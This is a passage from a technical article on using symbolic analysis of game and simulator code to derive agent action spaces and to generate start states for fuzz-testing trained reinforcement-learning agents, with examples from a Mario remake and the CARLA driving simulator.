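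Each path through this code becomes an action. For example, a character may jump only if it is on the ground and the player presses the jump button. The tool turns the ground condition into a quick check that runs during the game and hides the jump action while the character is in the air. When the agent chooses to jump, a solver works out which buttons to press. For a joystick or mouse, the tool divides the possible positions into a few ranges, such as left, centre and right.

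The analysis took 30 seconds per game on average and 101 seconds at most. Choosing the buttons added about 16 milliseconds during play. In a remake of Super Mario Bros., the tool found 157 actions, of which about 11 were available at a time.

Volokh and Halfond then trained agents from screen images with two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN. The PPO agents did about as well with the tool's actions as with hand-specified ones, and significantly better in the Mario game. The DQN agents did significantly worse with the tool's actions than with hand-specified ones in three of the seven games. Both algorithms usually did better with the tool's actions than with a general list of keys and mouse movements.

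Testers could use the same analysis to choose the actions in a forced-action test. Forcing every sequence of three actions would require 157³ tests, or about 3.9 million, if the search tried all 157 of the Mario game's actions at each step, but only 1,331 if it tried 11 valid actions at each step.

### A proposal for testing trained agents

All three methods help people train an agent or connect it to a game. None of the experiments shows that symbolic analysis finds more failures in a trained agent. A tester could adapt the methods for that purpose using the procedure proposed below, which these studies did not test.

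1. Choose the parts of the simulator that depend directly on the test case or decide the outcome, such as the weather settings and the collision check. Run them symbolically for one step.
2. Ask the solver for a state on each path. Add the conditions that an episode may start there and has not already ended.
3. Alter each state slightly to get more examples, and keep only those that still satisfy the path condition.
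4. Run the trained agent from all of these states. Record the failures and put the remaining states into a fuzzer's starting pool, together with some random ones.
5. During fuzzing, record which branches of the simulator each run takes. If no new branch has appeared for a long time, ask the solver for a state that reaches one.

Symbolic analysis should help most when a narrow condition in the code causes the danger. Suppose a driving simulator makes the road icy only if the temperature is between −0.5 and 0 °C and the rain setting is above 90. Temperatures range from −20 to 40 °C and rain from 0 to 100, so about one random start in 1,200 is icy. Suppose also that the agent crashes in a tenth of icy starts and nowhere else. Random testing ran 2,377 tests on CARLA in 12 hours, and that many tests would have only an 18% chance of finding a crash here.

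A solver could find an icy start almost at once, because the condition involves just two numbers, and it would not need to model how a car slides. If the fuzzer then ran half of the 2,377 tests on icy roads, varying the speeds and distances, it would find about 120 crashes.

The procedure helps less when the danger comes from the policy. The car that brakes at 49.5 metres crashes because of its own rule, and no branch in the simulator tests for that distance. The tester could add one decision of the policy to the analysis and search for states close to the point where the action changes, on either side of it. At 20 m/s, this could give 49.4 metres, from which the car stops, and 49.6 metres, from which it crashes. If the policy is a small network, a verifier could also find such states for a single decision.

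For Cart Pole, with its single region, the solver's states would probably be no better than random ones.

A language model could write some of the conditions in the second step, such as a rule that cars must not overlap at the start. If a condition is too loose, it allows impossible tests, which the simulator can often reject. Overly strict conditions are harder to notice because they exclude valid starts and any failures that begin there. The tester should therefore check the model's conditions against random starts that the simulator accepts.

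To test the procedure, researchers would have to run the same fuzzer on the same trained agent with different starting pools and compare the failures it finds. Time spent on the symbolic analysis would have to count toward the time limit. They would also have to count kinds of avoidable failure rather than individual failures, since a pool full of icy roads could produce hundreds of nearly identical crashes.

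Random starts would be too weak a baseline for the solver's states. Those states often lie at the limits of what a condition allows, and Lin and colleagues already found failures quickly by starting at the edges of the input ranges, without reading any code. If the solver's states did no better than those edge cases, the symbolic analysis would not be worth the time it takes.
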